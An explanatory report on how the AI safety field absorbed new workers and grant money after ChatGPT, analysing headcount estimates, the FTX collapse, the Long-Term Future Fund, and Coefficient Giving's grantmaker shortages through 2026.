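# How the AI safety field absorbed money and newcomers after ChatGPT

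## AI safety work before and after ChatGPT

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to keep a system's behaviour in line with what people intend (alignment), or study the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability). Non-technical work includes policy, governance and advocacy. The field is small. By one count, it had roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and roughly 1,100 in 2025. Over that period, many more people applied to join, and grant money first ran short and then grew sharply. How much good the extra applicants and money did depends on how much of each the field could absorb.

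Absorptive capacity is how much extra money, or how many extra people, a field can put to good use in a given time before the value of each addition falls sharply. A field can reach that limit while it still has plenty of important problems to solve. Suppose a foundation doubles its budget but keeps the same five people reading proposals. Those five must leave money unspent for longer, read each proposal less carefully, or give larger grants to people they already know.

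A shortage of selection, supervision, management or funding capacity could limit how much money and how many newcomers the AI safety field can absorb. Selectors have to judge from a form, a test and perhaps an interview which applicants will do good work. The people selected need supervisors, and becoming a good supervisor takes years of research. Projects and organisations also need managers, or researchers spend their days on contracts and hiring. Funding requires grantmakers (the people who find, assess and recommend grants) as well as money. A surplus of one capacity does little for a shortage of another, since a grant can't produce an experienced supervisor within a few months.

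The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund their own safety teams, governments run bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and universities employ professors whose groups work partly or wholly on safety. The source of funding affects how the field absorbs money and newcomers, because a company can hire with its own funds, while a new non-profit usually has to wait for a grantmaker's decision.

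A newcomer typically takes an introductory course and then applies for a fellowship, a programme of a few months in which an experienced researcher, the mentor, supervises the newcomer's project. The next step is a job or a grant for independent work. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a guide on a personal website, lists programmes that accept people from outside the usual academic and company hiring routes and that pay them, cover their costs or charge nothing. According to the guide, most of these programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. But they open applications only once or twice a year and for short periods, so a person who becomes interested in the wrong month may wait half a year to apply.

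### Counting the workers

The figures of 400 and 1,100 are estimates from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forums where much of the field holds its discussions. Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers. McAleese counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. He had estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022, and he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs for September 2025.

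He searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS gave him further data. He then visited the organisations' websites and estimated how many people at each worked on AI safety. Where only some of the staff did, he guessed the fraction. He listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. The headcounts are his informed guesses and can differ a good deal from an organisation's own estimate.

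Readers told McAleese that some of his counts were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group he had put at 10 FTEs, thought 18 was more accurate. The same reader objected that the post counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which left out academics who do the same work under another label, and that it omitted many Chinese groups, including some that use the label. McAleese accepted the point about labels. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, listed at 25 FTEs, guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very advanced AI, and expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes.

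The omissions are probably the larger error. In a comment on the forum thread *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, McAleese himself suspected that academic work on AI safety had grown faster than the new organisations had. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* also says 1,100 is likely an undercount and estimates "a few thousand" people. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice and urges many people to enter this field, partly because so few work in it. A low estimate would support that argument, so its decision to give a higher one has some credibility. But it doesn't explain how it reached "a few thousand", and the figure is too imprecise to calculate a growth rate.

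There is no count of the whole field for 2026 to compare with McAleese's, only partial evidence. For her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies had declined to give her their staffing figures. The firm found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. McAleese's lists contain 105 FTEs for the same companies, none of them at xAI.

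Very little of that gap can be attributed to a year's growth. Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health, participants in schemes that reward outsiders for finding faults, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, three of the companies told Olson that the number was too low, and Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 materially understated its own staff. None of the three offered a better figure. According to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an article in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, LinkedIn reported in October 2026 that demand for AI safety hires had risen 91% in a year. That figure covers jobs from technical research to building safeguards into products, and it measures how many people employers want to hire, which may be well above the number they find.

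### How fast the field grew

The field's total count grew from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year (the cube root of 1,100/400, minus one). The same calculation gives annual growth of 26% for technical work and 71% for non-technical work.

McAleese reports lower growth rates. He fitted curves to his estimates for every year from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year for technical FTEs, 24% for technical organisations and about 30% for non-technical FTEs. The longer period explains part of the difference. The non-technical rate can only be some kind of average, because he fitted a straight line to those estimates. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time.

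A more serious problem is that the 2022 and 2025 counts used different lists. He listed about 20 technical organisations in 2022, but his 2025 list includes 39 that already existed by the end of 2022. He may have counted some of their staff the first time in a residual group of independent and academic researchers. He also widened the definition of non-technical work. The 2022 count covered researchers, while the 2025 count includes campaigners such as Pause AI (20 FTEs) and regulators such as the European AI Office (50). One reader also disputed the starting figure of 100, having gone through the 2022 list one organisation at a time and counted about 55.

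The size of the field in 2022 can be estimated from the 2025 list by counting only the organisations that existed in 2022 and assigning them their 2025 staff. This gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs, which makes growth look much slower.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth with the 2025 list used for both years | Yearly growth from the curves for 2010–2025 |
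|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 600 | 26% | 16% | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | 71% | 18% | about 30% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | 17% | not given |

The constant list underestimates growth because it assumes that no organisation did any net hiring after 2022, while comparing the two original counts overestimates it because groups that McAleese had missed are treated as new. For technical work the true rate is probably between 16% and 26%, and his 21% is a sensible figure to use. For non-technical work the range is too wide to support any single rate, and much of the fivefold increase comes from the change of definition. Some outside evidence still suggests that the increase was large. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, who had tagged their profiles "AI governance", and by 2025 he found more than 300.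 But researchers choose their own tags, and some who adopted this one will have been doing the same work under an older name.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the growth

McAleese's graphs only partly support dating the surge from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. His technical series begins to climb quickly around 2020, while his non-technical series speeds up around 2023. The contrast is clearer when his tables are sorted by founding year.

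| Year founded | Technical organisations | Their FTEs | Non-technical organisations | Their FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 or earlier | 13 | 134 | 17 | 212 |
| 2020 | 3 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| 2021 | 9 | 110 | 2 | 26 |
| 2022 | 14 | 122 | 4 | 41 |
| 2023 | 10 | 136 | 7 | 88 |
| 2024 | 15 | 83 | 11 | 96 |
| 2025 (to September) | 5 | 24 | 2 | 11 |

The FTE figures are for 2025, not the founding year, and the technical columns include three groups that closed in 2024. Founders started 14 of the technical organisations in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Nearly all of 2022 came before ChatGPT. Anthropic, Redwood Research and MATS all date from 2021. The people behind these organisations were persuaded to work on AI safety before ChatGPT came out. Similarly, 80,000 Hours says it has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

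The exponential curve that McAleese fitted to his 2022 data implied 484 technical FTEs in 2025, and his new count was 604. ChatGPT's effects could not have shaped the curve, because its data ended in 2022, yet the curve accounted for four fifths of the later workforce. Some of the remaining 120 must be people at groups that the first list missed. This also suggests that the technical field was already on course to grow fast, though ChatGPT may have added to that growth.

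The case that ChatGPT drove growth is stronger for non-technical organisations, where the number of new ones rose from 2 in 2021 to 11 in 2024. That case depends heavily on government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office together account for 135 of the 438 FTEs at bodies founded in 2023 or later. Governments tend to respond to public attention, and ChatGPT brought a great deal of it. Still, the European AI Office exists to enforce a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Nor is every new entry a new group of people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, is listed both as a technical body that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy body founded that year.

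Founding dates are also a poor guide to when the field grew. McAleese drew his 2025 curves as if each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety FTEs as early as 2010. All growth therefore appears to come from new organisations. If Anthropic or Google DeepMind doubled a safety team in 2023 because of ChatGPT, the curves would place the new hires years too early. His list probably also leaves out some groups that failed before he began to search, which makes the early years look emptier than they were. One reader thought the curves were flattening by 2025, but McAleese replied that the year was not yet over.

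FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022, the same month ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT drew people towards the field just as the collapse took away money that would have paid them. Any later change in headcount is the net result of both events, and yearly totals cannot separate their effects. ChatGPT could therefore have greatly increased interest in the field but only modestly increased technical headcount, because money was short.

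Headcounts include only people in paid positions. If ChatGPT mainly increased the number of people who wanted to work on AI safety, the increase would appear first among applicants, and it could be very large without adding any full-time-equivalent staff.

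## More applicants and less grant money in 2022 and 2023

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mostly makes small grants to individuals, rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 between March 2022 and March 2023. Asya Bergal, then its chair, gave these figures in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). ChatGPT came out more than halfway through the second period, so it can't explain most of the rise. Bergal had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time, which may have increased the number of applications. The fund also supports work on pandemics and other risks, so the totals aren't limited to AI.

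Demand for grants stayed high in 2023. Lightspeed Grants, a new scheme with about $5 million to give, received roughly 600 applications for a total of about $150 million. The Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to several funders at once, received about 500. Some people presumably applied to both, and some of the projects must have been poor, so these figures are weak evidence of how many good projects lacked money. But the main AI safety funders gave about a third less in 2023 than in 2022.

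### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed when FTX collapsed that November. McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023, updated January 2025) that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. That was nearly half of what Open Philanthropy gave in the whole year.

The grants varied widely in size. Ought, a non-profit, received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell received $1.5 million for work on alignment theory. A training scheme called ML Safety Scholars got $490,000, and a set of prizes at a computer vision conference got $30,000. The fund seems to have accepted only about 4% of applications, even when it had plenty of money.

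*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a forum post built on a database of grants and other events, traces only $18.7 million of the fund's AI safety money to named grants. It compares this with the roughly $160 million the fund pledged at launch, and calls the gap a warning about announced funding. The comparison exaggerates the loss to AI safety because a large part of the pledge was meant for other causes. The $132 million in grants and investments that the fund's leaders had reported by July 2022 covered all their causes.

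FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and many grantees had to return money they had received in the previous three months. McAleese left grants made after 1 August out of his estimate for this reason. Some earlier recipients may also have kept money in reserve in case the courts reclaimed it. An organisation with an autumn grant could therefore be unable to commit to salaries even with money in the bank.

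Before FTX collapsed, people had expected its founders to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to reducing catastrophic risks, and some had planned on that basis. Soon after the collapse, the LTFF raised the standard a project had to meet because it judged that money had become scarcer across the field. It later raised the standard again because its own cash was running low. Bergal wrote that the fund received more applications after the collapse and that each decision became harder because rejected applicants had fewer other funders to turn to. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) describes a steady fall since 2022 in grants from effective altruism, the wider charitable movement from which most of these funders came, although data added later changed some of its conclusions.

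### Grant totals from 2014 to 2024

McAleese built his yearly series from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and a few other funds. For the years up to 2022, the table uses his spreadsheet totals as a reader copied them in 2023 while correcting a formula. For 2023 and 2024, it uses the sum of his later estimates for Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

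| Year | Grants by the main funders ($ million) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | |
| 2015 | 1.2 | rose |
| 2016 | 6.6 | rose |
| 2017 | 43.2 | rose |
| 2018 | 4.3 | fell |
| 2019 | 63.8 | rose |
| 2020 | 19.6 | fell |
| 2021 | 90.8 | rose |
| 2022 | 118.7 | rose |
| 2023 | about 80 | fell |
| 2024 | about 81 | almost unchanged |

McAleese warns that Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year grants, and his series counts each one in full in the year of the award. An $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021, for example, covered five years. Two other grants explain most of the early jumps. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million over five years to found a policy centre at Georgetown University in 2019. Without them, the totals for 2017 and 2019 would be roughly $13 million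 and $9 million, assuming the series includes the Georgetown grant, as the size of the 2019 total suggests. The falls in 2018 and 2020 therefore don't mean organisations suddenly had less to spend.

The second warning is about double counting. Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the LTFF's money, so the same dollar could appear once as a grant to the fund and again as the fund's grant to a researcher. McAleese removed the grants to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total.

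The fall in 2023 looks more real than the earlier ones because FTX's money was permanently gone. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants also fell, from over $70 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023, though the SFF's rose to about $30 million and made up part of the difference. In July 2023 McAleese had predicted that the main funders' grants would fall by about 30%, with $50 million coming from Open Philanthropy. Some readers thought this was too pessimistic and expected about $60 million from Open Philanthropy, because they had counted $36 million in its public grants by the end of July. Open Philanthropy ended up granting less than either estimate.

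A table that McAleese added in a comment on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024. That total includes sources that the main series leaves out, among them a government programme and a scheme run by OpenAI, so the rise from $80 million in 2023 is not evidence of a strong recovery. The three funders counted in both years gave nearly the same combined amount, with Open Philanthropy up to $63.6 million and the SFF down to $13.2 million.

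The series also omits AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which McAleese guessed was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It also leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking body, received in 2021. That gift was larger than all the grants in the table combined, yet McAleese estimated the institute's AI safety grants for 2024 at only $5 million. One reader had the impression that the institute didn't know how to spend the money. Grants could therefore be scarce even while a large amount of money had yet to be granted.

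### The Long-Term Future Fund

For individuals who had just finished a training programme, the LTFF mattered more than its size suggests. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, and anyone could apply at any time.

At first the number of grants kept up with demand. The fund made 34 grants worth $1.3 million in 2020 and 263 grants worth $9.1 million in the year to March 2023. Applications grew about fourfold and grants nearly eightfold, so the share of applicants who received money rose from 16% to 30%. The average grant stayed below $40,000. But part of that year came before FTX's collapse, and the fund's spending soon fell. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023) puts the fund's grants for 2022 at about $10 million, while McAleese puts the 2023 total at $6.67 million. The fund planned to give $8.4 million in 2024 but gave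 $5.4 million.

Fund managers had other jobs and generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week for the LTFF. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF and three other funds, had one full-time employee. Bergal reported that the median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, because a few people waited far longer. She accepted much of the blame for the delays because she had pushed to keep the application form open all year. This brought in many applications, and managers had to track hundreds of separate deadlines instead of setting aside a busy fortnight three times a year.

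High turnover made this worse. Two managers who were there when Bergal joined in 2020 left, and three more joined as permanent managers and then left, generally to focus on their other work. New managers' assessments took more of Bergal's time than experienced managers' did, and most applications went to only one manager before she checked them. In her words, the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She did not think the quality of the grants had fallen, though as the fund's chair she was not a neutral judge.

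The obvious remedy was to hire more managers, but the best candidates were often researchers. Bergal doubted that people doing good research should also take on grantmaking, and admitted that this made her a poor recruiter. A former manager replied in a comment that the fund had searched too narrowly and should hire people with more time and less expertise. The former manager thought that busy managers relied on personal networks, so money went mainly to people they already knew. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that he had found it difficult to hire fund managers. After trials with candidates he was less excited about, he was reluctant to appoint more people close to the minimum standard, but keener on junior posts under better management. The former manager's proposal is still the more promising one for a growing field, because it does not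 take an experienced researcher away from research for every few dozen applications.

By mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was short of money too. Its managers thought they could usefully grant $1 million a month, or $6 million over six months. By mid-September they had raised $3.3 million, including matching money from Open Philanthropy, which added $2 for every $1 from other donors. That left the fund $2.7 million short of its own target, or $450,000 a month. One manager said the LTFF was no longer very short of money for those six months, though it could still make good grants with more.

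Part of this shortage came from a decision by the fund and Open Philanthropy in 2023, unconnected with FTX, to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy had provided 40% of the fund's money in 2022. The temporary match replaced a guaranteed contribution, and by 21 December other donors had given enough to use up the full $3.5 million that Open Philanthropy had offered.

Several managers said that good projects were going unfunded. Lawrence Chan wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications in a batch he had assessed, and Oliver Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would go to some of the best projects he had seen as a grantmaker. Both statements appeared in an appeal for donations, but outsiders could check Habryka's reason, which was that many of the applicants had just finished MATS and wanted to continue the work they had begun there.

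### Open Philanthropy's shortage of grantmakers

In 2023, Open Philanthropy planned to increase its giving across all causes from $650 million to $700 million. But Ajeya Cotra, one of its grantmakers, wrote that September that its AI safety teams for technical research, governance and training newcomers were all understaffed and could not assess every plausible grant. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical AI safety grants, and she had begun making them in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. One colleague was due to join her in October, but she expected building up the team to take several more months.

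This explains why people in the field could disagree so sharply about whether money was short. In July 2023 the researcher John Wentworth wrote that grantmaking for alignment had gone, within a month or two, from having too few projects worth funding to having too little money. He relied mostly on word of mouth, but he was probably right for people applying to the LTFF or Lightspeed. Many people who wanted to do AI safety research itself could not apply to Open Philanthropy, which had no open application for them at the time. Another Open Philanthropy grantmaker warned outsiders not to take the absence of a grant as evidence that a project was poor.

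In 2023, these applicants would have benefited quickly from more money for the LTFF but little from more money for Open Philanthropy. The LTFF's part-time managers would have had to process the extra grants, though. The best use of Open Philanthropy's surplus may have been to pass more of it to funds that already had applicants, but Open Philanthropy and the LTFF were becoming more separate.

New organisations had particular difficulty getting grants, because a grantmaker had to study an unfamiliar team with no record. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a 2023 forum post, argued that the field needed more organisations able to employ people full time, even though most newcomers would normally do better to join an existing one. In 2024, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* still described Open Philanthropy as short of capacity and likely to miss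 new organisations that needed less than $250,000. However, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's later giving at $400 million in one year and $1 billion for the next.

McAleese suggested judging whether talent or money was scarcer by asking whether the field would gain more from one extra talented person or from that person's salary, say $100,000. If capable people are already waiting, the money is worth more because it can hire one of them. The test is useful, but the answer in 2023 depended on who held the money. At the LTFF, $100,000 could pay a waiting applicant, while at Open Philanthropy it might have gone unspent.

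### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that began in 2018, nearly closed in early 2024 because its organisers could not find enough funding. One former participant estimated that it cost about a fiftieth as much as MATS, though he considered MATS the better programme for those it admitted.

The camp's main argument for support was that it could train people without relying on established mentors. Linda Linsefors, who ran it with Remmelt Ellen, argued that after MATS had chosen its mentors and participants, there were still dozens of people who could supervise and hundreds worth supervising. Anyone could apply to lead a project at the camp by writing a plan that explained how the project might reduce the risk from AI, and the organisers helped applicants improve their plans. Each lead then recruited a team and worked on the project with them. Leads needed to understand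 one project well, but did not have to offer the broader guidance expected of a mentor.

Graduates praised the camp. One, who by then worked at the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that four of the six people on his interpretability team had attended, and that without the camp he might never have entered the field. Such praise is good evidence that capable people attended, but weaker evidence that the camp made them capable, because some would have found another route, and those who attended and then left the field are less likely to join a discussion about saving the camp.

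Others suspected that funders had good reasons to turn the camp down. One critic thought this more than 30% likely and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Critics doubted that inexperienced leads could teach inexperienced participants. They noted that a list of the camp's research contained only eight papers, and that the organisers had commissioned the favourable evaluation. Some objected to Ellen, who believed that nobody could make very advanced AI safe and had promoted writing on the subject that other researchers dismissed as crankery. He accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI progress, but Linsefors chose most of the projects, using broader criteria.

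The organisers answered that the camp existed to train people, so graduates' later work mattered more than papers written during it. They counted about 50 pieces of research, including forum posts. They said the lead evaluator had no connection with the camp, although a colleague of his had attended an early one. These replies are fair, but they don't settle the main question, because nobody had compared the camp's participants with similar people who had not attended.

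The refusals are hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy could not assess every plausible grant and the LTFF had raised its standard twice, so a rejection was weaker evidence about a project than it would have been in 2021. But the camp had run for years and many people in the field knew it, so it was less likely than a new group to have gone unnoticed. Some former participants donated, one of them €5,000, and the camp held its tenth edition in early 2025.

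### New money for academics

While small independent projects struggled, two new programmes offered money that suited universities better. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants, which offered $10 million for technical work such as interpretability and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Academic groups, graduate students, non-profits and individuals could all apply. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind the grants, later reported that it had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications and awarded $9.9 million. The number of applications is further evidence of demand for funding, though a well-known company offering large grants will also attract researchers with only a slight interest in safety. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, five months after announcing the grants.

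The US National Science Foundation committed $10 million in 2023 and another $10 million in 2024 to its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million, so not all of it was new money, and McAleese's figures for 2024 may count some of the money twice. The programme supported work on how AI systems behave in unfamiliar conditions and on inspecting their internal reasoning. Only universities and American non-profits outside academia could apply, so newcomers without an employer were ineligible.

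*A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its largest government entry, about $159 million for what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the £100 million the British government used to set up the institute's predecessor. The £100 million counts as AI safety spending, but it paid for a public body with its own staff and tasks and did not replace the LTFF for someone who needed $25,000 to continue a project.

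## Funders and grant assessors from 2024 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was still short of grantmakers after the field was no longer short of money. It doubled its AI safety grants in 2025 and expected to roughly triple them in 2026, but its grantmakers said they were still missing projects worth funding.

### How a grant gets made

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, describes the routine he followed for two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. When a grant begins with an application, the grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates it and, if it seems worth funding, writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve. The grantmaker can also reshape the proposal by suggesting a hire, asking for more spending on one part of the work, or making the second half of the money depend on milestones.

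Grantmakers initiate other grants themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that his governance team increasingly works out what the field lacks, searches for someone to found an organisation to provide it, and helps that person get started. This takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to an application or renewing a grant. The team closed its open call for governance proposals to free time for the search, though Muehlhauser would have preferred enough staff to do both.

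A small request can also lead to a much larger grant. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) recalls that the researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. Mendel encouraged him to plan something more ambitious and, after several conversations, gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try it. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software behaves as intended. According to Mendel, the founders say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. Mendel chose this example for a post meant to attract applicants, so it is probably more favorable than a typical grant.

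After the money has gone out, grantmakers advise organisations on strategy, help them recruit, and introduce people who might work together. Hazell guesses he spent a third of his time on tasks other than making grants.

Grantmakers who know a field assess proposals faster and more accurately. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. The colleague knew those areas less well, assessed proposals in them more slowly and was less comfortable defending those proposals. Hazell adds that a grant may look obviously good to someone who has spent months in a subfield, but not to the chief executive who has to approve it.

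### Funding estimates for 2025 and 2026

The 2026 funder bulletin that put Coefficient Giving's grants at $400 million and then $1 billion also covers ten other funders. Its compiler worked mostly from public information and warned that many of the numbers were best guesses. The 2026 figures are mid-year projections.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Projected for 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the projection | Staff (FTE) |
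|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | agrees with its own plans | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | first half of the year, doubled | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | guess from grants so far and a budget for all causes | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | a job advertisement | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | middle of a planned range of 20 to 40 | 8 |
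| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | none given | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | compiler's estimate | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | first half of the year, doubled | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | a plan to give ten times its first $400,000 | 1 |

These nine funders' total rises from $541 million to $1.78 billion. The remaining two are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, at about $10 million a year, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), at about $3 million. Some money appears in more than one row. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, and Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, whose gifts may pass through another fund. The compiler thought removing the overlaps would not change the overall picture much.

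Coefficient Giving's own figures differ slightly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and says the organisation is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and building up the field, so they may leave out some policy grants. The bulletin's compiler instead added up the public grants from two funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general.

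The $1 billion projection looks sound, and perhaps low. In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) still used that figure in a hiring notice for AI safety and biological risks together. By the autumn, it expected AI alone to exceed that amount, and it had separately committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. But a commitment may cover several years, so grantees won't spend the whole sum in 2026. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving also directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that total includes global health, animal welfare and its other causes.

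The $168 million figure for 2024 is more than two and a half times McAleese's estimate of $63.6 million. The wider definition explains some of the gap, and grants missing from the public database he used may explain more of it. The recovery from the lean period may therefore have begun in 2024, although his series shows almost no change that year.

The projections for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are less reliable. Longview's website showed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The compiler doubled the $177 million difference to project about $350 million for 2026, which assumes the second half of the year would match the first. A few large gifts early in the year would make that assumption wrong.

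The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. The compiler guessed that $250 million of the billion would go to AI safety. Some of that would fall outside AI safety as most other funders use the term, because the foundation's "AI resilience" programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of models.

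### How many people assess grants

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He made the estimate in 20 minutes and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related posts raised his estimate to between 70 and 90.

The 70 staff that the bulletin counts at Coefficient Giving cannot all be grantmakers in Hazell's narrower sense. The organisation also employs managers, chiefs of staff and operations staff, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists a programme operations associate on the technical team. Mendel wrote in November 2025 that this team had tripled in a year and still had only three grant investigators. Longview had about ten grantmakers, so even the top of Hazell's range leaves no more than 50 for Coefficient Giving. The actual number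 there was probably much lower, because other funders employ grantmakers too. The spring hiring round, for ten or more posts, may have added a few people between Hazell's count and the bulletin's.

The 2025 total of $541 million works out to between $9 million and $18 million per grantmaker, assuming there were 30 to 60 of them. This fits the spring hiring notice, which put Coefficient Giving's average at over $10 million a year. The same people would each have to distribute between $30 million and $59 million to meet the 2026 projection.

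Hiring kept pace with money in some teams during 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its staff while raising its grants from $40 million to over $140 million. Żurek (2026) reports in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year. Coefficient Giving's programme staff for catastrophic risks grew more slowly over a longer period. Hazell compared archived staff lists and found that their number had roughly doubled, or slightly more, between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. He worried that money was growing much faster than the number of people able to grant it. Żurek guessed that a foundation could not safely expand faster than Longview had, but no funder had said so.

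### The 2025 call for technical proposals

Mendel and two colleagues announced Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research on 6 February 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), the organisation expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and possibly much more if the applications were good enough. Typical grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million. The $40 million could pay for 8 of the largest grants or 800 of the smallest, which would place very different demands on staff.

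The call covered 21 research areas, including tests of whether AI systems can hide dangerous behaviour and ways of monitoring a model's internal activity. The organisers warned that they had favoured areas their assessors already knew, so an applicant's chances depended partly on who worked at the funder. They also set a higher standard for some subjects, such as conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people.

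Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest and could expect a reply within two weeks. Those who passed then submitted research plans, a timeline, a budget and an account of how they would organise the work. These documents and a short video call would usually be enough for a small grant, while larger grants required more discussion. The funder aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and checked legal matters before paying. The main deadline was 15 April, but the form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for applicants whom the assessors had asked to revise their ideas. Late applicants faced slower replies because most of the staff had moved on to later stages.

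The short first form saved time for both sides and made it easy to apply. The organisers encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they would accept a grant, because they wanted to learn how much demand there was. There seems to be no public count of applications or awards, so outsiders can't tell whether applicants had a better success rate than in OpenAI's Superalignment scheme, which funded about 2% of them. There also seems to be no public figure for the money finally spent. The planned $40 million would have been less than a third of the technical team's yearly total of $140 million, but actual spending can't be worked out from that total because it includes grants the team made outside the call.

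### Projects that went unexamined

Hazell says that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals that might have deserved funding rejected or left waiting, mostly because there were too few people to evaluate them. Promising ideas for new projects also went unexplored. Mendel told outsiders that if they wished the technical team would do something, there was a good chance the team lacked the capacity to think about it or the expertise to judge proposals. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars "in an account for another year".

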